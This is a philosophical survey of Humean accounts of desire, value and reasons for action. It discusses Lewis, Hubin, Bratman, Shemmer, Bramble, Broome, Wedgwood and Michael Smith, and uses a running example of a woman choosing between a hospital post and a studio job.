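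A theory like Lewis's explains the method well, because on his view the response under the right conditions makes something a value. It explains the criticism less well. If the friend tells the woman that she would value modesty after imagining it fully, she can answer "So what?" She has learned something about her own dispositions, but she may not see why it should count against anything she wants.

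Svavarsdóttir suggests that a defender of the theory should reconsider why people ask about value. On this view, the point of asking is to go through the exercise of imagining and responding. If people just wanted the correct answer, they would be happy to get it from an oracle, but an oracle might be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you have just started a thriller.

This reply makes sense of much of the soul-searching people actually do. If the woman imagines her classmate's envy in detail, she may come to find it too trivial to want. But the reply gives the friend less than he hoped for. If she completes the exercise, still wants to be envied and no longer minds wanting it, the exercise has given him no ground for saying that she is wrong.

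Svavarsdóttir also doubts that Lewis captured what people ordinarily mean by "value". He thought our values could not differ from what we are disposed to value, and asked anyone who disagreed for a detailed story of how they could. She mentions someone who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that doing so has great value. She suggests that theology could supply the detail Lewis wanted. A believer might hold that God decides what is valuable and that human beings are too corrupt to respond to it properly, however vividly they imagine it. If such a story makes sense, Lewis's definition doesn't match the ordinary concept. Svavarsdóttir thinks it could still be defensible as a proposal to change the concept.

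### Disowned desires and innocent whims

Hubin also explains values as motives, but not as desires about desires. He describes them roughly as motives that tend to last, to remain stable when the person reflects on them, and to be central to her psychology, meaning they help explain many of the other things she wants. He admits that this is far from a definition. He is more interested in the role values play in deliberation, which he approaches by asking which desires give people reasons to act.

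The standard Humean rule is that every intrinsic desire gives some reason to satisfy it. Hubin thinks the most serious problem for this rule is what he calls *alien desires*, which a person feels but doesn't regard as fully her own. Some religious fundamentalists attribute such urges to the devil. Hubin also sees a difference between saying "I want a drink", as a person looking for a bar would, and saying "I have a desire for a drink", as a person who hopes to be rid of the desire might say to a psychiatrist.

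A Humean could reply that an alien desire does give a reason, but one so outweighed that nobody notices it. Hubin accepts this reply for some strange impulses. People at the edge of a cliff sometimes feel a fascination with stepping off, and a critic may insist that they have no reason at all to do it. Hubin compares this critic to a passenger in a speedboat who claims to know, just from the ride, that no weak propeller is pushing the other way. He adds that some of these impulses may not be desires at all, since a person can toy with the idea of wanting to jump, much as she can entertain a thought without believing it.

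But Hubin finds this reply less plausible for alien desires that are strong and persistent. If stronger desires give stronger reasons, an unwilling addict with a bad enough craving could have most reason to take the drug. The Humean would at least have to limit how strong a reason a craving can give. Hubin thinks it is more accurate to say that the craving gives the addict no reason at all.

One way to get this result is to say that only a person's values give her reasons, so the addict has no reason to take a drug he doesn't value. But this rule excludes too much. Hubin imagines walking home from a formal occasion in the rain and suddenly wanting to take off his shoes, roll up his trousers and stamp through the puddles. He would sacrifice nothing he cares about, and he seems to have a reason to do it, even though stamping through puddles is hardly one of his values. The rule would also exclude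 someone's desire for a brownie after smelling a fresh batch, and Hubin's brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois.

A defender of the rule could say that Hubin values spontaneity and that splashing in puddles serves this value. Hubin thinks this explanation is wrong. In his view, he has a reason to splash because he feels like splashing, and he doesn't need a more serious motive.

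His solution is to let values act as a filter. On what he calls the *value-screened* view, a desire gives a person a reason unless it conflicts with her values. The three rules give these verdicts:

| The person wants | Every intrinsic desire gives a reason | Only values give reasons | Desires give reasons unless they conflict with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drug he hates craving | Some reason | No reason | No reason |
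| to splash in puddles, on a whim | Some reason | No reason | Some reason |
| to ease other people's pain, a settled value | Some reason | Some reason | Some reason |

Only the value-screened rule separates the craving from the whim. Its verdict depends on how each desire relates to the person's values, so it can differ between people who have the same whim. An officer who valued the dignity of her uniform might have no reason to splash through puddles in it.

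Screening a desire out is different from outweighing it. Suppose the two jobs were equal for the woman in every other way. If her wish to be envied gave her even a tiny reason, she would have more reason to choose the studio. If the wish is screened out because it conflicts with her values, it gives her no reason and the jobs remain equal.

The rule depends on what counts as a conflict, which Hubin says he has not worked out. A desire can't conflict with a person's values merely because satisfying it would leave less time or money for something she values. The woman values easing people's pain, and free evenings would leave her less time for that. If this were a conflict in Hubin's sense, her desire for free evenings would give her no reason to prefer the studio, and she would have nothing to weigh. A conflict presumably has to be more direct. The wish to be envied, for example, is a wish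 for the kind of satisfaction she thinks a decent person should do without.

Conflicts between values raise another difficulty that Hubin leaves unsolved. Imagine a nurse who values both loyalty and honesty and wants to report a colleague's mistake. Reporting it would be disloyal, so under the rule, her desire seems to give her no reason to do so, even though honesty requires it. Read literally, the rule might even let each value screen out the other, leaving her with no reason either to report the mistake or to keep quiet.

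Hubin's examples of alien desires also include the lust of a puritanical preacher. The rule implies that the preacher's lust gives him no reason to act on it if his puritanism is a settled value. Many people would say that the preacher's problem is his puritanism. Hubin can't say this unless the preacher has some other value that counts against the puritanism.

### Policies about which desires to count

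Michael Bratman explains in more detail how a person can give one of her desires a special standing. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, describes his view. A person *endorses* a desire when she meets three conditions:

- She has a policy of treating the desire as giving her reasons.
- This policy doesn't conflict with her other policies about which desires to treat in this way.
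- She does treat the desire as giving her reasons, or is prepared to.

An agent can treat a desire as reason-giving without believing that it really gives her reasons. If treating it this way required that belief, Bratman's account would presuppose the authority it is supposed to explain.

Shemmer gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but thinks he ought to stay in and work. He knows that he tends to overwork and has a policy of giving some weight to his desire for entertainment, so he goes out. The woman could have the opposite policy and give no weight to other people's envy when she chooses a job, though she might go on wanting to be envied for years.

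A policy has a better claim to settle a conflict than a second-order volition. It covers a whole range of occasions, it has to be consistent with the woman's other policies, and it determines what she takes into account when she deliberates. Watson's objection that a desire about desires is just one more desire in the conflict is therefore harder to make against a policy. But she could have adopted a different policy, and we still need to know whether her adopting this one gives it any authority.

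Shemmer defends a version of the Humean view in which a desire gives a reason only if it is intrinsic and fully informed and the person endorses it after rational deliberation. This is stricter than Hubin's rule, because the man in the rain would need a policy of indulging harmless whims before his whim could give him a reason. Hubin thinks no such extra justification is needed.

Shemmer's main concern is an argument that he finds in Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit, which runs as follows:

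1. A desire can't give a person a reason to keep that same desire.
2. A desire that gives her no reason to keep it gives her no reason to act on it either.
3. So no desire gives anyone a reason to act on it.

Shemmer accepts the second premise. Suppose a person had a reason to act on a desire but no reason to keep it. If she were able to get rid of the desire, she could do so without being irrational, and her reason to act would disappear with it. But Shemmer thinks that, other things being equal, it is irrational to will away one's reasons. He concludes that if she has a reason to act on the desire, she must also have a reason to keep it.

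Whims are a problem for this premise. If the urge to splash in puddles fades before the man reaches one, he has lost his reason to splash, but it is hard to believe that he had any reason to keep the urge. The premise is more plausible for values. If someone offered the woman a pill that would make her indifferent to other people's pain, she would probably refuse it, partly out of concern for those people.

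Shemmer avoids the argument's conclusion by rejecting its first premise. He holds that an endorsed desire does give a person a reason to keep it. If a man adopts a child because he wants to be a father and endorses this desire, he gives himself a reason to go on wanting to be a father. Endorsed desires partly make up who a person is, so they give her some reason to stay as she is.

Parfit thinks a desire to be in pain in the future clearly couldn't give someone a reason to keep that desire. Shemmer replies that most people have a policy of ignoring passing desires that would cause them discomfort later, so a desire for pain gives them no reasons. He suspects that Parfit's intuition comes from such cases. This explains why the example seems odd, but the two still disagree, because Shemmer accepts that the desire might give reasons to an unusual person who endorsed it, and Parfit would deny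 this.

To make self-justification less mysterious, Shemmer compares a person to a community that votes on new members. A new member gets a vote, which she will presumably use to support her own membership. The comparison explains how a desire could keep its place, but a bully who joined the community would also vote for himself. Shemmer agrees that a decision can't justify itself and says it can only support later, similar decisions. The person's original decision to endorse the desire therefore lacks that support.

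### Why should the value win?

All these accounts face the same objection. If valuing is a motive that a person happens to have, why should it have authority over her other motives?

The objection is strongest when the value is less attractive than the desire. A manager who prides herself on being tough might pity an employee she is about to dismiss, and be ashamed of it. Toughness is her settled value, and the pity is alien to her. On Hubin's rule, the pity gives her no reason to be kinder. If her friends think she should trust the pity, they need a standard that doesn't come from what she values.

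A defender could appeal to *stability over time*. The woman might spend ten years at the studio, while her wish to impress her classmate might last a few months, so she will probably regret it if she takes the job to satisfy that wish. This is a useful criticism, and if she now cares about how satisfied she will be later, she is choosing poor means to her own end. But we can criticize her choice of means without giving values a special role. Lasting a long time doesn't give a motive authority either. A prejudice can last a lifetime, and the addict's craving may have lasted longer than any of his resolutions to quit.

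Hubin's requirement that values remain stable under reflection is more promising, since the addict might keep craving the drug without ever approving of the craving. But whether a motive survives reflection depends partly on the person's other motives. The manager may reflect for a long time and become even more committed to toughness. That would show that toughness fits her other motives, but she would need a further argument to show that anyone who rejects it has reasoned badly.

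Others say that values have authority because they are more fully the agent's own than his other motives are. Frankfurt and Bratman both try to explain how motives can differ in this way. On this view, the addict governs himself when he refuses the drug and is overpowered by his desire when he takes it. This explains why he might ask his friends to hide the drug, and why they would be respecting his wishes if they did.

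But failing to govern oneself isn't obviously irrational. Shemmer says that endorsement reflects how an attitude relates to the agent's identity, not the attitude's "normative authority". Someone who wholeheartedly endorses his own cruelty governs himself when he is cruel. A moment of mercy may be out of character for him, but that alone doesn't show that it is irrational. So we can use this reply to identify which side of a conflict a person is on, but not to show that her side is right.

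The strongest reply is that values organize deliberation. A person who considered every desire on every occasion would find it hard to carry out a plan, so people need some settled way of deciding what to take into account. Hubin thinks that beings capable of autonomous agency must be able to give some of their motives no weight. A simpler creature with only desires could not do this, and each of its desires would give it a reason.

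*The Primacy of the Passions* goes further and holds that value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. If so, a value isn't just one more desire competing with the others, and Watson's objection to Frankfurt doesn't apply in the same way. But the order still depends on which desires the person started with, so two careful people could end up with very different orders.

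This reply gives the friend what looks like a criticism of the woman's reasoning. Suppose she has resolved not to let envy count and hasn't changed her mind, but he notices that she keeps mentioning her classmate as a point in the studio's favour. She is counting something that her own policy excludes, which resembles failing to take the means to an end she still has. Anyone who thinks reason requires coherence can call this a fault of reason, though philosophers who doubt that requirement will doubt this criticism too.

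Even so, she can restore coherence either by no longer counting the envy or by giving up the policy. The friend would like her to stop counting the envy, but her inconsistency doesn't require that. Hubin thinks people have limited freedom to choose which of their concerns will serve as values, so she may be able to change the policy deliberately. The friend could suspect her of deceiving herself if she gave it up only to excuse the choice she was about to make, but he would need a different objection if she gave it up because she had decided that wanting to be admired is nothing to be ashamed of.

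The criticism also applies only to what she does with the desire. Hubin says that an alien desire which gives no reason is not irrational in itself, and that it needn't be inconsistent with the person's other desires. The unwilling addict who feels the craving every day but never lets it count in his deliberation has made no mistake. Neither has the woman if she imagines her classmate's face, enjoys the thought, and then compares the two jobs without taking it into account.

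## Deriving desires from beliefs about what is good

The friend would have a better criticism if the woman's values were beliefs. Suppose she believes it is bad to make other people envious, rather than just being ashamed of wanting to. Her belief is either true or false, and if it is true, she wants something bad. If basic values are beliefs about what is good, the desires that depend on them can be mistaken in much the same way as her desire for a post on a ward that is about to close.

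Such beliefs might also help her rank the two posts. Easing pain and having free evenings are very different, but if both are good, one may be better than the other, regardless of how strongly she wants each.

### A single desire for the good

In *Evaluative Beliefs First*, Bramble defends an extreme version of this view. He holds that each of us has exactly one intrinsic desire, that things go better rather than worse, and that every other desire combines this one with a belief that something would be good in some way. He means good for the world, considered impersonally, rather than good for the person who wants it.

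The woman said that she wanted the patients to be in less pain and had no further reason. On Bramble's view, she does have a further reason, which is that she believes their pain is bad. Her desire to ease it is therefore a derived desire, as are all her other desires except the desire for the good itself.

If desires derive from beliefs about what is good, a critic can challenge far more of them than Hume allowed, because almost every desire rests on a belief that can be disputed. Someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger must believe, at least for the moment, that the scratch would be worse, and that belief is false.

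An obvious objection is that people often want things without thinking they are good. Bramble's examples include wanting to smash icicles and hoping that a car chase on television ends in a crash. He replies that people may only *feel like* doing such things, meaning they vividly anticipate some pleasure or relief. Feeling like doing something is different from wanting to do it, since someone can want to go to the dentist without feeling like it.

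This reply is less convincing when people act, as some squash players do when they hit their opponents. Bramble suggests that a person under great stress can briefly lose sight of how bad it would be to injure someone, perhaps for long enough to act. He explains temptation similarly. When Alex, who is on a diet, is offered chocolate cake, he notices that the thought of eating it is starting to change his mind about what would be best. On this view, willpower is the effort of concentrating on his original judgement until the temptation passes.

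Many dieters will recognize this, but some will say that they ate the cake while fully aware that they shouldn't. Bramble has to say that they are wrong about what they believed at the time. He admits that he hasn't proved his account of temptation and claims only that it is promising.

His positive argument starts from pleasure and pain. People care about these first, and he thinks most animals never care about anything else. He explains this by saying that pleasure is so obviously good, and pain so obviously bad, that even a cat can be hazily aware of it. On his view, evolution had to make nutritious food pleasant because no creature could want food for its own sake. But a Humean can say that animals want pleasure for its own sake without having any beliefs about value. She would still have to explain why nearly all animals share this desire, but that seems easier than explaining how a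 cat could have such beliefs.

Even if Bramble is right, a critic still can't judge the desire for the good. Bramble thinks intrinsic desires are "brute existences" that aren't aimed at getting anything right, so they can't be fitting or unfitting. If the woman asks why she should want things to go well, he can answer that she already does, as does every creature that wants anything. This may end the conversation, but it doesn't show that the desire is correct. If there could be creatures that necessarily wanted things to go badly, then by the same reasoning they should make things worse.

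Bramble accepts that reasons depend on desires. He supports this with the case of aliens who want to kill us for our resources and are incapable of caring about us. They seem to have every reason to invade and no reason not to. But this example fits badly with his own theory, which implies that if the aliens want anything, they want things to go well. The deaths of billions of people would be bad, so the aliens would have a reason not to invade. Bramble acknowledges that some of his opponents will still be dissatisfied, because they think people would have a reason to treat others well whatever their desires.

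A single desire for the good also doesn't guarantee a single scale of goodness. Bramble thinks that only pleasure and the avoidance of pain ultimately make things good. That might provide a scale if we could measure every pleasure and pain in the same units, but he says his theory doesn't depend on this. If there are several basic goods and nothing ranks them against each other, the woman can want things to go as well as possible and correctly believe that each post is good in its own way. She will still have no preference between them.

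### Lewis's argument from decision theory

Bramble's claim is about what desires consist of. A more cautious view is that *rational* people's desires match their beliefs about what is good, whatever desires consist of. Lewis (1999) argues against a precise version of this view in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988.

Lewis starts with a department that must hire either Neiss or Meane. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have overcome your desires, but Lewis replies that you also want to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold" because you feel no enthusiasm for it, but cold desires can move people too.

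Since both sides can describe the vote in their own terms, Lewis needs a different kind of argument. He considers the thesis that a rational person desires a thing exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. If V(A) is the strength of her desire for A on a scale from 0 to 1, and P gives her degrees of belief as probabilities, the thesis is

V(A) = P(A is good).

His argument uses *conditional probability*. The probability of B given A is

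P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If half of all days are rainy, and a quarter of all days are both rainy and windy, the probability of wind given rain is one-half. On the standard theory, when someone learns A and nothing else, her new probability for B should be her old probability for B given A.

Lewis also assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, an assumption his critics call *Invariance*. Learning A doesn't change the weights in Jeffrey's average, because they are already probabilities given A. So the average changes only if the value of one of the possibilities changes. Lewis thought that none of these values would change, as long as we describe each possibility fully enough to include what would be good in it.

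Now suppose the thesis holds both before and after the woman learns A. Before, her desire for A equals P(A is good), and afterwards it equals P(A is good | A). By Invariance the two desires are equally strong, so

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

In other words, whether A is true must never be evidence about whether A is good. But she can easily learn something that makes it evidence. Let A be the claim that she gets the hospital post. She may or may not get it, and it may or may not be good; suppose she starts by giving each of these four possibilities a probability of ¼. A nurse then tells her that the hospital gives its bad posts to anyone who applies, so if this one is bad, she has got it. What she has learned is equivalent to "A, or A is good", and it rules out only the possibility that the post is bad and she didn't get it.

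| | At first | After the nurse's news | After also learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets it and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| She gets it and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| She doesn't get it and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| She doesn't get it and it is not good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **P(A is good)** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **P(A is good, given A)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thesis implies that after hearing from the nurse, the woman should want the post to degree 2/3. If the hospital then rings to say that she has got it, the thesis implies that she should want it only to degree 1/2. But by Invariance, the call shouldn't change how much she wants it. So she can't satisfy the thesis both before and after the call.

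Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it wouldn't help to require only that desire and belief be nearly equal or proportional, since the two probabilities can differ greatly.

### Expected goodness

Judging by the table, the thesis goes wrong because the probability of 2/3 includes the possibility that the post is good but she doesn't get it. That possibility seems irrelevant if she is asking how welcome it would be to learn that she has got the post.

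Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person's desire for a thing should equal its *expected goodness* instead. If Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree *i*, then

V(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ | A).

Suppose the world is good to degree 1 if she gets a good post and 0 if she gets a bad one. The expected goodness of getting the post is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½ in all three columns of the table. Neither the nurse's news nor the phone call changes this value, so Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise.

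Broome's formula also allows for degrees of goodness, which Lewis's simple thesis does not. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that this is a problem for the simple thesis even if Lewis's own argument fails. If two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat and you are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, the thesis implies that your desire to save her should be close to 1. But saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, and no probability can be close to 2. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the thesis would make saving both only about 5% more desirable. They add that with six friends in the water, your confidence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than 1/6.

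This seems decisive against the simple thesis, because how sure someone is that a thing is good is different from how good she thinks it is.

Expected goodness could also help with the weight the woman couldn't settle on. Suppose there is a correct weight for helping others, and she is 40% confident that it is 0.4 and 60% confident that it is 0.6. The hospital's expected total is then 0.4 × 4.4 + 0.6 × 5.6 = 5.12, and the studio's is 0.4 × 5.4 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 4.92. She should prefer the hospital, even though she doesn't know which weight is right.

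This calculation works only if she is uncertain about a fact, and if a point on one weighting is worth as much as a point on the other. If the two posts are on a par, as Chang thinks such options can be, there is no single correct weight for her to be uncertain about, and the calculation can't supply one.

Broome thinks that both Humeans and their opponents should accept his formula. As Stefánsson and Bradley quote him, the two sides disagree about what ultimately determines how good a world is, and Humeans think that people's desires do. The friend could therefore persuade the woman to follow expected goodness without knowing whether he had appealed to anything beyond desire.

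### Other replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit notice that Lewis's argument treats "A is good" as the same claim throughout. If its meaning depends partly on the speaker's attitudes, the claim may change whenever her beliefs change. For example, on a view G. E. Moore discussed, someone who calls a thing good is reporting that she approves of it. The 2/3 would then be the probability of the claim as the woman understood it before the nurse spoke. Her desire might now match a different claim, with a probability of 1/2.

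Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it made the view too easy to defend. We could always find some claim with the right probability, but we would have no reason to say that it means A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar theories give such claims a content that varies with the agent. On one of these, the right option is the one with the most expected goodness according to the agent's own beliefs, so what is right for her depends on her probabilities even if what is good does not.

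The version in which "good" itself varies between speakers is less useful to a critic. If the woman calls the studio good and the friend denies it, each may be correctly reporting their own approval. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has made a mistake. That gives the friend a reason to keep talking to her, but he can no longer simply say that her belief is false.

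In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate claims about the facts from claims about value. They show that desire can match belief without violating Invariance if a person's beliefs about the two are independent and she learns only facts. The nurse's news isn't purely factual, because it connects getting the post with the post's being good.

The two kinds of claim are hard to separate in practice. Whether the hospital post is good depends partly on facts, such as whether the ward is about to close, so "the post is good" isn't a pure claim about value either. Bradley and List accept that the separation won't always be possible, and think the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts. But where getting a thing is evidence about whether it is good, they see no reason to accept Invariance. Given what the nurse has told her, it would be natural for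 the woman to want the post less once she learned she had got it.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance for a more general reason. Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and nobody welcomes news she already has. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to learn that she will. If she would pay to make something true, she would presumably stop offering money once she knew it was true already. On this measure, anything desirable becomes neutral when a person becomes certain of it. That needn't change which worlds are better than others, because only the numbers have moved. (*Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* notes that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.)

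This creates a problem for Broome's formula, which also seems to imply Invariance because learning A doesn't change any probability given A. Stefánsson and Bradley solve it by letting a world move from one level of goodness to another as the person learns more. The formula then fits Jeffrey's theory, but its levels measure improvement over what she expected rather than how good a world is in itself.

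Another reply uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Getting the hospital post doesn't make it a bad one, so after the nurse's news the chance that getting it would turn out well is 2/3, as the original thesis requires. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but think that his opponents may be able to avoid it this way. Lewis used causal decision theory for choosing actions but thought that how desirable something is was a separate question. In any case, the example of Ann and Bob still counts against a causal thesis that classes things only as good or not good.

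Lewis's theorem therefore shows only that, given Invariance and the standard rule for learning, the strength of a rational person's desire for A can't always equal the probability of one fixed claim that A is good. It would equally refute the corresponding Humean claim, which replaces "A is good" with "A would satisfy my desires". The theorem doesn't show that beliefs about goodness never produce desires, or that a person's desires needn't conform to those beliefs. Nor does it refute Bramble's view, since he doesn't say that the strength of a desire equals the probability of a belief.

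### Choosing by goodness or by preference

Broome's formula resembles the rule for expected utility, but its numbers come from the woman's beliefs about goodness, while her utilities come from her preferences. Suppose she gives the hospital an expected goodness of 5 and the studio 4, but prefers the studio, and her preferences are all consistent. If she ought to maximize expected utility, she should take the studio, but if she ought to maximize expected goodness, taking it would be a mistake by the standard of her own beliefs.

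Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, defends the second rule. Instead of asking what authority preferences have, he argues that Humeans can't find a kind of preference that does what their own theory requires. He considers three things that "preferring" might mean:

- *Liking one thing more than another.* People can like a witty but callous man's company in one way and dislike it in another, without being irrational. Such mixed feelings don't produce a consistent ranking.
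- *Choosing one thing over another.* Faced with the hospital and the studio, the woman might regard both as acceptable choices. If someone adds a slightly improved hospital post, the original is no longer acceptable, but the studio still is. She now seems to prefer the studio to the original hospital post, although she had no preference between them before. No set of utilities can represent both attitudes.
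- *Judging one thing better than another.* This can't just mean being more confident that it is better, because a person may think one option probably slightly better but possibly much worse. She has to consider how much better or worse it might be. If preferring the hospital means expecting more goodness from it, her preferences will be consistent, but then goodness guides her choice and utility has nothing left to do.

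Wedgwood concludes that a rational choice is one that maximizes expected goodness, of a special kind he calls *choiceworthiness*.

The Humean has a good answer to the second case, which is that the woman's preferences stay the same while which options are acceptable depends on what else is on offer. She prefers the improved hospital post to the original and has no preference between the studio and either post. When the improved post is available, she rejects the original because she prefers the improved one. The studio remains acceptable because she prefers neither post to it.

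A Humean can also question whether the list is complete. Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Wedgwood can't see how this differs from a judgement about value, and he thinks that a desire resulting from reasoning would be a kind of judgement or choice. But in Williams's example, someone who wants an entertaining evening thinks about it and ends up wanting to go to a concert. This person needn't believe that concerts make the world better, or that anyone who prefers the cinema is wrong. If the woman can rank the two posts in the same way, her ranking is the kind of preference the Humean needs.

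Choiceworthiness raises its own difficulties. Wedgwood accepts that for any ordinary kind of good, a rational person might choose 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble's expected value is 100.5. He therefore says choiceworthiness must be a special kind of goodness, "tailor-made" for a theory of rational choice. He also thinks it ranks some options only partially and can depend on which other options are available.

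We then need to know where the degrees of choiceworthiness come from. If Wedgwood derives them from facts about which choices are rational, the friend must know whether taking the studio is rational before he can say how choiceworthy it is. To base a criticism on choiceworthiness, he needs an independent way to find out how good the two posts are.

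## Asking what an ideal agent would desire

Michael Smith has an independent account of what makes something good. He thinks a thing is desirable for its own sake if people would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were free of every fault that reasoning can find. If Smith is right, the friend can tell the woman that she is wrong about what is good, and his claim will be about what she would want without those faults. Smith considers this a form of naturalism because it doesn't treat goodness as something beyond the facts that science can study.

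The account needs a way to criticize intrinsic desires, and a requirement to take the means to one's ends isn't enough. As Smith (1988) pointed out in *Reason and Desire*, moral norms concern what people ought to want whether or not they want anything else.

### Bringing scattered desires together

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith set three conditions for being fully rational. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) lists them as having no false beliefs, having all relevant true beliefs, and deliberating correctly. Smith agreed with Williams that correct deliberation includes imagination, but he thought it more important for people to ask whether their desires can be systematically justified. They do this by the method John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting their general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

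Suppose the woman now works at the hospital. She wants her own patients to be in less pain, she wants her sister's migraines to stop, and she can't bear to see a stray dog limping. But she is indifferent to the patients in the ward across the corridor. Smith suggests, in a later paper quoted by Overton (1996), that a person might improve such a set of desires by adding a more general one that justifies the rest. A desire for there to be less pain, whoever feels it, would connect her three desires. It would also lead her to want the patients across the corridor to be in less pain, even though she had no false beliefs about them before.

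Smith thinks the new set of desires is rationally preferable to the old one if it is more coherent and unified. Hubin doubts this. He imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires neater by wanting every kind of berry and no citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake this would correct. Overton adds that a person need not adopt a set of desires just because it is more unified than another, since many other sets might serve equally well. The woman could also make her desires more uniform by ceasing to care about the dog.

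Her desires seem more open to this criticism than a taste for fruit. If she wants her sister's migraines to stop because they hurt, her reason applies equally to the patients across the corridor. But the criticism then depends on what she accepts as a justification. Hubin finds coherence easier to defend as a virtue of values than of desires. Smith can't simply start with values, though, because he explains what is valuable by what people with coherent desires would want.

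### The demand for convergence

Smith also thought coherence was not enough, since two people's desires can be equally coherent and still differ arbitrarily. Because desires can't be true, he proposed *convergence* as a substitute for truth. An intrinsic desire is free of fault only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were otherwise free of fault would share it.

"Everyone" has to include every possible rational being. Even if all actual people wanted only pleasure, there could have been people who all wanted something else. Their agreement would be an accident, and what is good would depend on who happened to exist. Smith held that unless all possible rational beings would converge on the same desires, nobody would have any reasons at all.

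Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds this hard to take seriously. It would mean he had no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him, unless every possible rational being agreed about everything. Smith worried that without convergence, people who seemed to disagree about reasons would be talking about different things. But if the friend and a colleague disagree about whether the woman has a reason to leave the hospital, even a Humean can say that both are talking about the same fact, namely what she would want if she deliberated well.

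Smith, who prefers beer to wine, treated such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. Rational people could therefore like different drinks and still agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar.

Sobel shows that this still requires a great deal of agreement. He borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and *ideals*. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Full convergence would require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ideals that nobody thinks others must share. The woman might want to go on being useful even if she stopped caring about it, while her colleague is happy to do whatever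 she finds herself wanting in ten years. Smith's view implies that at least one of them would change her mind if she were fully rational.

Strandberg (2024) raises another difficulty with including desires among a person's circumstances in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*. Smith thinks people should treat their ideal selves as advisers rather than examples. For instance, a squash player has just been humiliated and badly wants to hit his opponent. His ideal self would calmly shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave the court in case he lost control. Strandberg points out that a calmer player in the same position could get different advice, so what people have reason to do may still depend on their actual desires. If we count the anger as part of the first player's circumstances, the two players' circumstances differ, but then it is hard to say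 in what sense their reasons are independent of what they want.

### Would ideal agents agree?

Smith was optimistic about convergence because moral argument often produces agreement, and he expected it to work better as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. Sobel replies that past agreement is weak evidence. Much of it came from bad arguments, pressure on people who couldn't object, a moral vocabulary that everyone already shared, or religious authority, which Smith didn't expect fully rational people to accept. Smith's claim would need historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Even agreement among all living people wouldn't be enough, since they could reach it by killing the dissenters.

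The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect fully coherent desires to converge as fully coherent a priori beliefs, which are beliefs people can justify by thinking alone. But mathematicians who disagree can look for an error in a proof, and many people would say that they eventually agree because the theorem is true. Smith can't explain agreement about what is desirable in the same way, because in his theory something is desirable only if ideal agents would all want it.

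Hubin accepts that facts can sometimes change even an intrinsic desire. Someone who loves dangerous sports may try to stop loving them when he learns how much they frighten his family. But this happens because he also cares about his family, and Hubin gives three reasons to doubt that better information and deliberation would lead all rational beings to the same desires:

- *Some start too far apart.* One person wants others to flourish for its own sake, and another wants them to suffer and die. Each could make his desires more systematic without moving any closer to the other.
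- *Deliberation can drive people apart.* Two people begin with slightly different views on how steeply to tax high incomes. As they learn more and make their desires more coherent, one comes to want a radically equal society and the other a free market with very little government.
- *One person's desires may fit together in several ways.* The woman could unify her desires about her patients, her sister and the dog by wanting there to be less pain, or by wanting the creatures she comes across to be cared for. The first desire would extend to people she will never meet, and the second would not. If both sets are equally coherent, there is no single answer to the question of what she would want if she were ideal.

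Hubin concludes that reasons can be relative to what each person wants. But if the third point is right, a Humean who uses coherence to idealize people also has a problem, because even one person's ideal desires may be indeterminate.

### Why Smith changed his mind

Smith's hope for convergence depended on his view that it is incoherent to believe a thing is desirable without wanting it. If argument improves people's beliefs about what is desirable, it should therefore improve their intrinsic desires too, and ideal reasoners who reached the same beliefs would have the same desires.

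Even this connection is open to question. Strandberg considers someone who has a false belief about what she would want if her desires were fully coherent. If she acquires the desire she believes she would have, her desires fit her beliefs better, but she now has a desire she would lack if her desires were fully coherent. She needs to know which of these two conflicting standards of coherence to follow.

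Smith himself gave up the argument for a different reason. Thirty years after the book, he describes two imaginary philosophers named Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at their work, and each takes the other's arguments seriously. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who thinks we should maximize everyone's welfare, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who derives moral rules from principles that people could justify to each other. Both finish in reflective equilibrium, with desires that match their beliefs, and each is satisfied with his grounds for rejecting the other's premises.

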